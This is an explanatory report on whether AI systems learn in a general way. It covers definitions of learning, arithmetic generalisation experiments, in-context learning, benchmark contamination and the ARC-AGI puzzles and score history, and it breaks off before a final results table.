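# General learning in robots and AI systems, and how to judge claims about machine creativity

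## What do "learning", "general" and "strong AI" mean here?

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program adjusts itself to examples, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote the rules. Chatbots, image generators and most newer robots use it. Some researchers and onlookers think these systems learn in a general way, as people do, while others think they fit the tasks in their training and little else. People also disagree about the related question of whether a machine will ever create anything. These disagreements are partly about facts, but they also arise because people use "learning", "general" and "strong AI" to mean different things.

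### Mitchell's definition of learning

A standard definition of learning comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. As worded in Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*, a program learns from experience E, for a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at those tasks, measured by P, improves with E. Anyone can check whether a program meets this definition by specifying E, T and P, then comparing its performance before and after the experience.

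Mitchell's definition is also broad. Riddle (1999) pointed out in her course notes that it covers rote learning, caching (storing an answer to avoid working it out twice), and even a database that users keep up to date, since the database answers queries better after each entry. Herbert Simon's 1983 definition, which appears alongside Mitchell's in course slides from the University of Minnesota Duluth, is a little more demanding. It requires the change to help with the same task or with "tasks drawn from the same population", so it includes new cases, but only those of the same kind.

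So a program can learn in Mitchell's sense even if nobody knows whether the improvement extends beyond the examples, how many examples it took, or how wide the class of tasks is. Most arguments about AI are about these three questions.

### An example: two-digit sums

The 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, form 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs. Suppose we pick 4,050 pairs at random, give a system those sums with their answers, and then test it on all 8,100. T is adding two-digit numbers, E is the 4,050 solved sums, and P is the share of exact answers.

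The simplest learner memorizes the sums it is given. It can answer those, which are half of all pairs, but no new ones. Because it started with no answers, it has learned by Mitchell's definition. A second learner also memorizes the sums but ignores the order of the two numbers, so 47 + 38 also gives it the answer to 38 + 47. About half of the new pairs are old pairs reversed, so it can answer those too. A third learner works out how to add the units, carry, and add the tens. A fourth uses the same procedure but isn't limited to two columns.

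| What the system acquired | Old pairs (4,050) | New pairs (4,050) | All pairs | Three-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table of answers | all | none | 50% | none |
| A table, order ignored | all | about 2,000 | about 75% | none |
| A rule for two columns | all | all | 100% | none |
| A rule for any number of columns | all | all | 100% | all |

A system that correctly adds the two-digit pairs it was trained on has fitted its data, and one that also adds new two-digit pairs has generalised, though only within one kind of case. Three-digit sums are out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in kind from anything in the training data. We need them to tell whether the system has learned addition as people understand it or only a rule for two columns.

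The choice of performance measure, P, also matters. Suppose a system answers each new addition problem with the stored answer to a neighbouring one, such as using the answer to 47 + 38 for 47 + 39. Nearly all its answers will be off by one. It has learned next to nothing about new pairs if P counts only exact answers, but it gets more than nine in ten of them right if P accepts an error of one.

### What networks do with sums

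The systems in dispute are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer runs an example through the calculation, compares the result with the right answer, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. When the network is in use, its parameters usually stay fixed.

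Researchers have run experiments similar to the two-digit one. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of a table for division modulo 97, an arithmetic that wraps round at 97 as a clock wraps round at 12. Each number was a single symbol, so the network couldn't see its digits. Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all of that half right. On the other half, it barely improved before 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy only near a million. The same network thus had stored a table of answers early on and had something much more like a rule later. On one formula that was more complicated, the network never reached that later stage, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

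Whether and when a network generalises also depends on how much data it is trained on. For addition modulo 113, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that networks generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the addition table and late when trained on 30 to 50%. With 10 or 20%, they had still not generalised after 40,000 passes through the data. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduced the long delay with half of an addition table. The type of network therefore doesn't determine by itself whether it memorises or generalises.

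Small neural networks can learn addition in a way that fairly counts as generalisation. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to add numbers below 100 almost flawlessly from about 1,500 of the 10,000 possible sums. Another network added numbers that had never appeared in its training, even when the researchers withheld half of all the numbers up to three digits. It wrote its answers last digit first, which makes carrying easier.

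The networks failed to add numbers of lengths that were missing from their training. Those trained on sums of up to seven digits failed at eight, and those trained on one and three digits failed at two. In one logged case, the researchers gave 8465 + 3541 to a network trained to write out each step on numbers of up to three digits. It dropped a digit from each number and returned 1197, the correct sum of 846 and 351. The researchers concluded that it had not learned the operation "in all generality". Such failures are still easy to produce in small networks. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), networks scored zero on addition with seven-to-ten-digit inputs in every mixture of tasks that included addition.

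A problem can be new to a system without being different in kind from those it has seen, because it may fall in a gap inside the familiar range. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained networks on single-digit sums and differences but held back every one that combined 5 and 7. The smallest network, with about 1,500 parameters, got all of them right, and the larger ones got none. But the small network scored 0% on addition once numbers up to 19 were included, and Barron and White declined to call what it had done generalisation. Four withheld expressions are also thin evidence for any conclusion about network size.

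People can disagree about what counts as a different kind of problem. Adding a third column of digits is more of the same for a child who has learned to carry, but it is a new kind of problem for a network that has tied its answers to fixed positions. *Does "generalization" generalize?*, a blog post by shash42, proposes replacing the in-or-out division with a continuous spectrum of how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has met. That is probably a better way to describe generalisation, but testers still have to draw a line somewhere, and their results mean little unless they state where they drew it.

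### Fine-tuning and in-context learning

Developers can change what a trained model does by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This alters the model's parameters. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, on addition problems. The model got 2% right before fine-tuning, 34% after fine-tuning on 1,000 plain sums, and 99.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 sums with every step written out.

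With in-context learning, a model picks up a task from instructions or worked examples that the user puts in the input, and its parameters don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, established the terms zero-shot (no worked examples), one-shot (one) and few-shot (a few, typically 10 to 100). On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

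Mitchell's definition covers in-context learning because the model improves with experience, although the improvement is lost when the examples are removed. (Continual learning means gaining skills after release and keeping them, without losing the old ones.) The definition doesn't settle whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. GPT-3's developers chose terms that left this open, in a passage that *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition, and describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge that the model already has.

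### Having a skill and acquiring skills

Three machines could all get the same 8,100 sums right: a pocket calculator, a table containing every answer, and a network that learned from 1,500 examples. Their scores would be identical, but only the network would have generalised. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or data. He proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, and designed a set of puzzles to measure this.

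One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. It had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, using a version of the game with 16 of its more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

People understandably misjudge such programs by reasoning about them as they would about a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a broader ability to learn it. That inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill in some other way. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. Skill is also often all that anyone needs, as with a calculator, and Chollet himself calls performance on the task the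 right measure when the task is the only goal.

Narrow AI is competent only in a fixed range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly human breadth of ability, though there is no agreed test for it. Chollet describes a spectrum between the two. The least general systems handle new examples of a known task. More general ones can cope with a whole domain, such as a household robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. The most general can take on tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have encountered before. In his view, even human generality has limits, just as the human body can climb Everest and swim the Channel but could not survive on Venus.

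"Strong AI" today usually means AI with general human-level capability. The philosopher John Searle used the phrase for the thesis that a computer running the right program would thereby have a mind, a thesis he argued against in 1980. In this report, "strong AI" refers to human-level capability unless Searle is named.

### Four kinds of claim

"Computers can't really do that" may be any of several claims, and they call for different evidence.

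The claim that machines can't do something may mean that it is impossible in principle. Only an argument that covers every possible machine can support this, such as a mathematical proof or an analysis of what the act requires. Failures of existing systems don't support it, however many there are, and one success refutes it. For example, in *Rational Transductors* (2026), a network trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits added numbers of 1,000 digits perfectly. This refutes the claim that no network could learn addition from short sums and extend it to far longer ones. The network's design suited it to tracking a carry, so by Chollet's reckoning the designers supplied part of the skill, but the claim is still false.

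It may mean that the task is beyond present methods. Failures do count as evidence for this claim, especially when they persist through more data, larger models and longer training, and when someone can explain them. In the same experiment, a standard Transformer scored 0% at 100 digits. Anyone making such a claim has to say which methods it covers, because small changes to a method can change what it can do. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) summarises work in which special formatting and similar aids let Transformers handle sums two to three times longer than those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy. Patriota (2024), in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer*, reported that a new training procedure let a very small Transformer trained on two-digit sums add numbers of unseen length.

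A claim that something will or will not happen by a given date is a forecast. Until that date, the relevant evidence is the rate of recent progress, how similar forecasts turned out and the forecaster's track record. Proof that the thing is possible doesn't settle the forecast, and neither does a current test score. A forecast can be checked only if it has a date and an outcome that opponents would judge in the same way. "Machines will be creative one day" has neither, so it could never be shown to be wrong.

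Finally, people claim that a capability already exists. A demonstration can establish this, so the doubts worth raising are about the demonstration. The training data may have included test questions or their answers, which is called contamination. People or the harness (the software that feeds a model its input, keeps its notes and carries out its actions) may have done part of the work. The claim may also be broader than the test. For example, a perfect score on two-digit sums shows only that a network can add two-digit numbers.

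People go wrong when they use evidence for one of these claims to support another. A network's failure to add eight-digit numbers is evidence about that network and its training, not evidence that machines will never add. A perfect score on a familiar kind of sum is equally poor evidence that general ability is a few years away.

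## Do language models learn, or only fit what they have seen?

A language model is a network that continues text, and developers train it in several stages. A single sum can show what each stage changes. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), a paper on causal reasoning in language models, uses the example of 27 + 62, which is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base nine. Base nine has no digit for nine, so 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 does the same.

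### What training changes

The first stage is pretraining. Software cuts a vast collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from those before it by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text reads "27 + 62 = 89", 89 is a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 10%. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next, which here is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. The error would be 0.51 at a probability of 60%, and zero at 100%.

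The computer then works backwards through the calculation to find how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger. This rate of change is the gradient, and every parameter takes a small step against it:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient

With a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, one training step changes a parameter from 0.300 to 0.298. In practice, each step averages the gradient over many passages, and developers repeat these steps until the model has processed trillions of tokens.

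Base-nine sums are rare in ordinary text, so nearly every training step that involves "27 + 62 =" makes 89 more likely. The model can reduce its error by storing that answer or by developing a way to add, and the error measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of step, so fine-tuning a model on base-nine sums would make it more likely to write 100 after "27 + 62 =", perhaps even when the user wants the answer in base ten.

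In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem instead of copying text, and a program or another model scores them. The update makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. For the base-nine sum, the scoring program only compares the final answer with 100. If two attempts in eight reach 100, the working in those two becomes more likely, including any faulty step that still led to the right answer. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, so the method depends on the model already getting some answers right. Developers use this method heavily for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

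### What changes without training

When a user writes "these numbers are in base nine" and adds a few solved sums, the language model's parameters don't change. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network's activations change instead. These are the intermediate values it calculates from the input. The network uses the values for earlier tokens when it processes each new token, so the solved sums affect how it handles the next sum.

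Learning from examples in the context works somewhat like training. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that running the network with a context is mathematically equivalent to making a "low-rank" update (an adjustment with a simple structure) to some of its weights, then running it without the context. In effect, the examples create a temporary version of the network.

Researchers disagree about whether the temporary network has learned a new task or recognised one from pretraining. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) analysed an idealised case in which the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that a model can learn those tasks efficiently from a prompt, and concluded that the model is mostly identifying the task. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found experimentally that models can learn novel tasks in context but struggle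 to fully overcome preferences from pretraining. In the base-nine case, such a preference would favour 89.

### The case that models interpolate

To interpolate is to estimate an unknown value from known ones around it. Sceptics think language models do this with text. They argue that a model trained on most of the public web can answer by blending nearby examples, because its training data contains something similar to nearly every question people ask. Nobody can remember that much text, so people mistake the model's coverage for understanding. On this view, good results on exams and ordinary programming are weak evidence that a model has learned a general method, because it could get them without one.

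Later training widens a model's coverage one area at a time. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes how developers do this now that they have used nearly all the open text on the web. To improve a model at one programming language or a niche in medicine, they find or generate relevant data, then clean and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. A typical person has read and practised far less, yet can generalise to a far wider range of tasks.

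The sceptics conclude that a model can do many tasks without learning in a general way. If developers train it on thousands of narrow tasks, each user finds it competent, but the developers have had to supply data for every skill separately. This fits Chollet's idea of buying skill with data.

Ng says language models do generalise to a limited degree. He considers them much more general than earlier systems and expects piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress. His letter draws on his long experience as a practitioner and contains no measurements. People need schooling and practice too, so the need for training doesn't show that a system only interpolates. The amount of training each new skill takes is stronger evidence.

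### A procedure inside a network

Those who disagree with the sceptics reply that a network can reduce its error by forming a procedure and reusing it. The clearest case is in the 2023 paper *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which analysed the internal workings of a small network that had learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the addition table.

Imagine a clock face with 113 positions. Each number is an angle, and adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. The network had arrived at this method by itself. It represented each input as the sine and cosine of its angle, then combined them using school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For inputs a and b, it scored each possible answer c by

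cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a whole number that sets how fast the clock turns. This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. On a single clock with k = 1, the neighbouring answers score about 0.998, which is almost as good. The network therefore added up the scores from several clocks turning at different speeds, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

The researchers tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance collapsed without the few it relied on, but removing the others did no harm. They also found that the procedure had begun to form well before accuracy on new sums improved. These results rule out the claim that gradient steps can only produce a table of answers. However, the network was tiny and was trained thousands of times on a single task.

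Evidence from actual language models is less clear-cut. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) studied in-context learning in Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes, with snapshots saved during training. Some researchers attribute in-context learning only to memorising huge amounts of data, others to a symbolic algorithm, a procedure that works on any symbols whatever they stand for. The study found that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but isn't an independent symbolic algorithm.

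### Facts in reverse

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can also say who directed it. A language model fine-tuned on a sentence that puts her name first often can't, a failure known as the reversal curse. This may be because a gradient step on that sentence makes the description more likely after the name, but doesn't directly make the name more likely after the description.

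*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information. The first test used 3,600 one-sentence examples about invented celebrities. For some, the name always came before the description. In the test, the model had to pick the name from four options when given the description.

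Before fine-tuning, the model scored close to chance, which confirmed that the facts were new to it. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, far worse than guessing, because it always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence. When the researchers put all the sentences in the prompt instead, it scored almost perfectly.

The gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning was smaller in a richer test. The team took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced its vocabulary with nonsense words (dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes"), and described it in 2,200 short articles. With fine-tuning alone, the model now had some above-chance success on reversed facts, possibly because it could infer the answer indirectly from other facts in the articles. In-context learning still did better overall, but it hardly helped with categories that had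 only one fact in the articles. On some of the tests, a smaller version of the model did worse with in-context learning than after fine-tuning.

The researchers also had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the training documents, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This greatly improved fine-tuning, which in many cases then beat in-context learning.

Both sides can use this result. The model could draw the inferences when the statements were in its context, which is hard to explain as retrieval of stored answers, since the celebrities were invented. But fine-tuning produced the same ability only after someone added the inferences to the training data, which is the kind of piecemeal coverage Ng describes. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash models and no reasoning models, although other studies have found the reversal failure in several models.

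### Rules learned from examples

Learning a rule from examples is harder than drawing inferences from stated facts. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), the largest test of rule learning covered here, tested four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, on nine tasks and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model. The tasks used as little natural language as possible. In one, the model had to decide whether a string of ones and zeros contained an even number of zeros. In others, it had to check a route through a maze or work out the balance in a vending machine. The prompts contained up to 100 examples.

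De Wynter used a stricter definition of learning than Mitchell's. It requires a learner to keep its error low even when the test cases come from a different distribution than the examples, such as strings produced with different probabilities.

Accuracy rose with the number of examples and peaked at 50 to 100, many more than most people mean by "a few". The table gives the best average across the models for four of the tasks.

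| Task | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% |
| Check a route through a maze | 63% |
| Decide whether one string is another reversed | 61% |
| Calculate a vending-machine balance | 16% |

De Wynter deliberately mislabelled about 5% of the items, so models that scored 94% had practically solved the first task. The first three tasks have yes-or-no answers, and guessing would get about 50%, so the models had learned little about reversed strings. The answer to the vending-machine task is a number, so its 16% isn't directly comparable with the other scores.

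Two further findings suggest that the models were picking up regularities in the examples rather than the rule. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy with many examples was close to that with real instructions. Accuracy also fell as the test strings differed more from the examples, and it fell fastest when the prompt asked for step-by-step working, though this method gave the best results on four tasks.

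De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. That is a fair summary for these four models. The study did not test reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still be sensitive to shifts in the test data. Simpler learners such as decision trees beat the models' average in half the tasks, but they had a training set of 2,000 items, while a prompt held at most 100.

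### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Researchers can also take a task that a model does well and change one of its rules. The best-known tests of this kind, also history by now, are from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They altered 11 tasks. In one, a programming language counted list positions from one instead of zero, and in another the knights and bishops swapped places on the chessboard. If a model has a general method for the task, it should do about as well under the new rule. GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition depended heavily on the base:

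| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum alone | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Request to work step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, with 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly gave the next number after a base-nine number 90% of the time, so it hadn't simply misunderstood what base nine was. It also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 8 and 16 are further from ten. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, which suggests that how often a base appears in the training text affects how well GPT-4 does in it.

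The bottom row is evidence that language models do learn. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4's accuracy at base-nine addition from 38.6% to 88.4%, though they were too few to give it a table of base-nine sums. It must already have had most of a method for addition, which the examples helped it adapt. Wu and colleagues themselves say that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

GPT-4's scores are more than three years old, and the evidence on newer models is less complete. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes a base-five addition problem that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, got wrong despite hints, examples and step-by-step working. This single failure doesn't show how often the model fails.

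*Executable Counterfactuals* argues that the base-nine test is too easy in one respect, because it states the new rule outright. Suppose a 10-kilometre taxi ride costs £25, at £2 a kilometre plus a fixed fee. To work out what 15 kilometres would have cost, we must first infer that the fee was £5, then calculate £35. On school-level maths problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a stated change and 68.6% when it first had to infer something hidden. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, scored 95.1% and 82.2%. These gaps partly reflect the extra step, so they don't measure only how much the models rely on familiar problems.

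In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models on addition and multiplication in bases seven and ten, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. A model that solves a ten-digit sum on its ninth attempt is very unlikely to have guessed or memorized the answer, but it doesn't apply its procedure reliably either. None of these newer studies repeats GPT-4's base-nine test under the same conditions, so GPT-4's 23.4% on that test shouldn't be used as evidence about the models of 2026.

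### Checking for contamination

A model may also score high on a familiar test because the answers were in its training data. Developers can search their own training data for test questions. Outsiders usually can't, so they compare scores on old and new questions, reword the questions, or try to get the model to reproduce material it could only have got from the test.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) used recitation as evidence of memorization. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from 12 public Python projects. A model has to fix each bug without access to the tests used to check the fix. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter, which was not in the problem statement. GPT-5.2's working included the detail that the project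 had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the official solution to each task and up to 15 turns to try different approaches. A second model judged how much task-specific detail each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini produced the changed code with its line numbers when given only a task's identification number.

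The audit also found errors that push scores down. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, didn't solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or roughly one in six of the full set. Many of the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. The best reported score was 80.9%, close to the most a model could score if it failed all the flawed problems. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results page now labels it "Flawed".

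A model that recites an answer must have seen it before, but the recitation doesn't show how many points this added to the model's score. The model may also have seen answers it fails to recite, since a different prompt might have worked. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. Some of the rise in coding scores is therefore not evidence of better programming, but we can't tell from this audit how much.

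### Does the difference matter in practice?

Whether a model interpolates or follows a general procedure makes no difference to a user whose questions resemble the training data, because the answers are equally good. It matters to a developer who must pay for each new skill, and to a user with an unusual problem, who may get a fluent but wrong answer with no warning that the problem is unlike the training data.

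The most telling test would compare how a task's difficulty and its rarity in the training data affect a model's accuracy. Testers would invent rules after the model's training ended, keep them off the internet, and use them to set a task as hard as a familiar one. They would check that the model understood the rules, then make both tasks longer. A general learner should lose accuracy at a similar rate on both, while a model that only interpolates should lose it faster on the unfamiliar one. By this measure, GPT-4 behaved like an interpolator. When it worked step by step, its accuracy fell from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums in base ten, but from 38.6% to 14.6% in base nine. The ARC puzzles, which are deliberately unfamiliar, apply a similar idea to newer models.

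As a more practical test, developers could give a model the manual for software it has never practised on and see whether it becomes as competent as it is with software that had its own training environment. Success across many such programs would be strong evidence against Ng's picture of piecemeal progress, even if the model forgot everything when the session ended.

New rules always reuse some familiar ideas, so a sceptic could call any success interpolation. That claim is uninformative because no result could count against it, and people learn from familiar ideas too. A model can also be interpolating and learning at the same time. The network that added modulo 113 filled in the missing 70% of a table, which is clearly interpolation, and it did so with a procedure that gives the right answer for every pair.

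## How do AI systems do on puzzles made to be unfamiliar?

Language models do best on problems that resemble their training data, so testing whether a model can learn requires problems that don't. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* introduced a set of such puzzles in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Two harder versions have followed. AI systems did badly on each version at first and well later. On the third, the best score under the standard test conditions rose from 0.50% to 62.7% between March and September 2026.

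### Chollet's measure

Because developers can buy skill, Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for one task:

efficiency = (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the information the system had before it started the task, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples don't supply. A system's intelligence is the average of this figure over a stated range of tasks.

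Suppose two systems both reach full skill, counted as 1, at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If the first needed 1 unit of priors and experience and the second needed 100, the first has an efficiency of 0.5 and the second has an efficiency of 0.005. A system that has already seen every possible question with its answer scores zero, because it has no new questions to generalise to.

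Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them by the length of the shortest program that would do a task, and no general method exists for finding that program. His puzzles are instead designed to hold the other terms roughly constant. They require only "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, such as the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle gives a handful of examples, and no two puzzles are alike. A higher score should mean more efficient learning, provided the system hasn't practised on similar puzzles.

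### A grid puzzle

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle of this kind with grids of a single row, in which 0 is an empty cell, 5 is grey and 2 is red:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 5 5 5 0 0 5 0 5 5 | 0 2 2 2 0 0 5 0 5 5 |
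| Example 2 | 5 0 5 5 0 5 5 5 5 0 | 5 0 5 5 0 2 2 2 2 0 |
| Example 3 | 5 5 0 5 5 5 0 5 0 0 | 5 5 0 2 2 2 0 5 0 0 |
| Test | 5 5 5 5 5 0 5 5 0 5 | ? |

Each input contains three grey bars, and the longest one always turns red. Position can't be the reason, since the red bar comes first in one example, in the middle in another and last in the third. The bars in the test grid have lengths of five, two and one, so the answer is 2 2 2 2 2 0 5 5 0 5.

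ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but requires several steps of reasoning, such as applying one rule to the result of another. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and their competitions. It tested the ARC-AGI-2 tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve all of them.

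### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. No one tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover how the guards and moving patrols in a maze behave. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help.

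The games test several abilities that the grid puzzles don't. A grid puzzle shows all the evidence at once and makes the goal clear. In a game, the player has to decide what to try, work out the rules from the results, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a, then

level score = (h ÷ a)²

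with a cap on the ratio at 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%, though testers stop a run at five times the human figure. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so a system that finishes the first four at twice the human count, and fails the last, gets 0.25 × 10/15, or about 17%. Thinking is free. Only moves in the game count.

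The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished every level of each game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept those that met this standard. The baseline h is the action count of the middle player among those who completed that level (the slower of the two middle players if their number was even), so people who gave up don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of the public games that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible given how the baseline works. A score of 100% represents a successful first-time player, who does better than the average tester.

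### How the scores rose

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best score was still only 33% before the 2024 competition, which raised it to 55.5%. The main advance was test-time training, in which a system trains briefly on the examples in each new puzzle before answering it. At the end of 2024, a preview of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reached 87.5%.

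Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were a real change. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper states that language models without this step still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even after years of growth in their training data. This supports the sceptics' account of pretraining, though not of everything developers have added since.

*ARC-AGI-2*, published in May 2025, reported that o3 scored 3.0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the ARC Prize Foundation's own tests. By the end of that year Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles. ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 90.4% in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 95.0% for the company's new model.

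Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started again near zero. At its release in March 2026, the best was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. At that time, the foundation compared models with the second-best of its ten human players. A revised paper in April used the middle player instead, and on that more lenient scale Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The news site EconoTimes (2026) still gave that figure for Astra on 28 October. The foundation measured all of these scores on its 55 "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish.

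Scores drop from high on one version to low on the next partly because the designers look for tasks that current models can't do. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A score near zero at release shows that the designers found such tasks, but not how long the tasks will stay difficult. Twice so far, the difficulty has lasted less than eighteen months.

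### Why Astra has two scores

On the day Astra came out, the foundation reported scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, using the same model and games. The harnesses differed in what the model could keep from one move to the next, and neither trained the model's parameters.

OpenAI explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. It kept a record of the model's past moves and any notes in its replies, but dropped the oldest part once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A model that had just worked out what a lever does therefore had to write it down in its reply or work it out again. ARC Prize calls this the Standard harness and uses it to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

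The other, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the private working between moves and replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model does (costs are rounded to the nearest $1,000):

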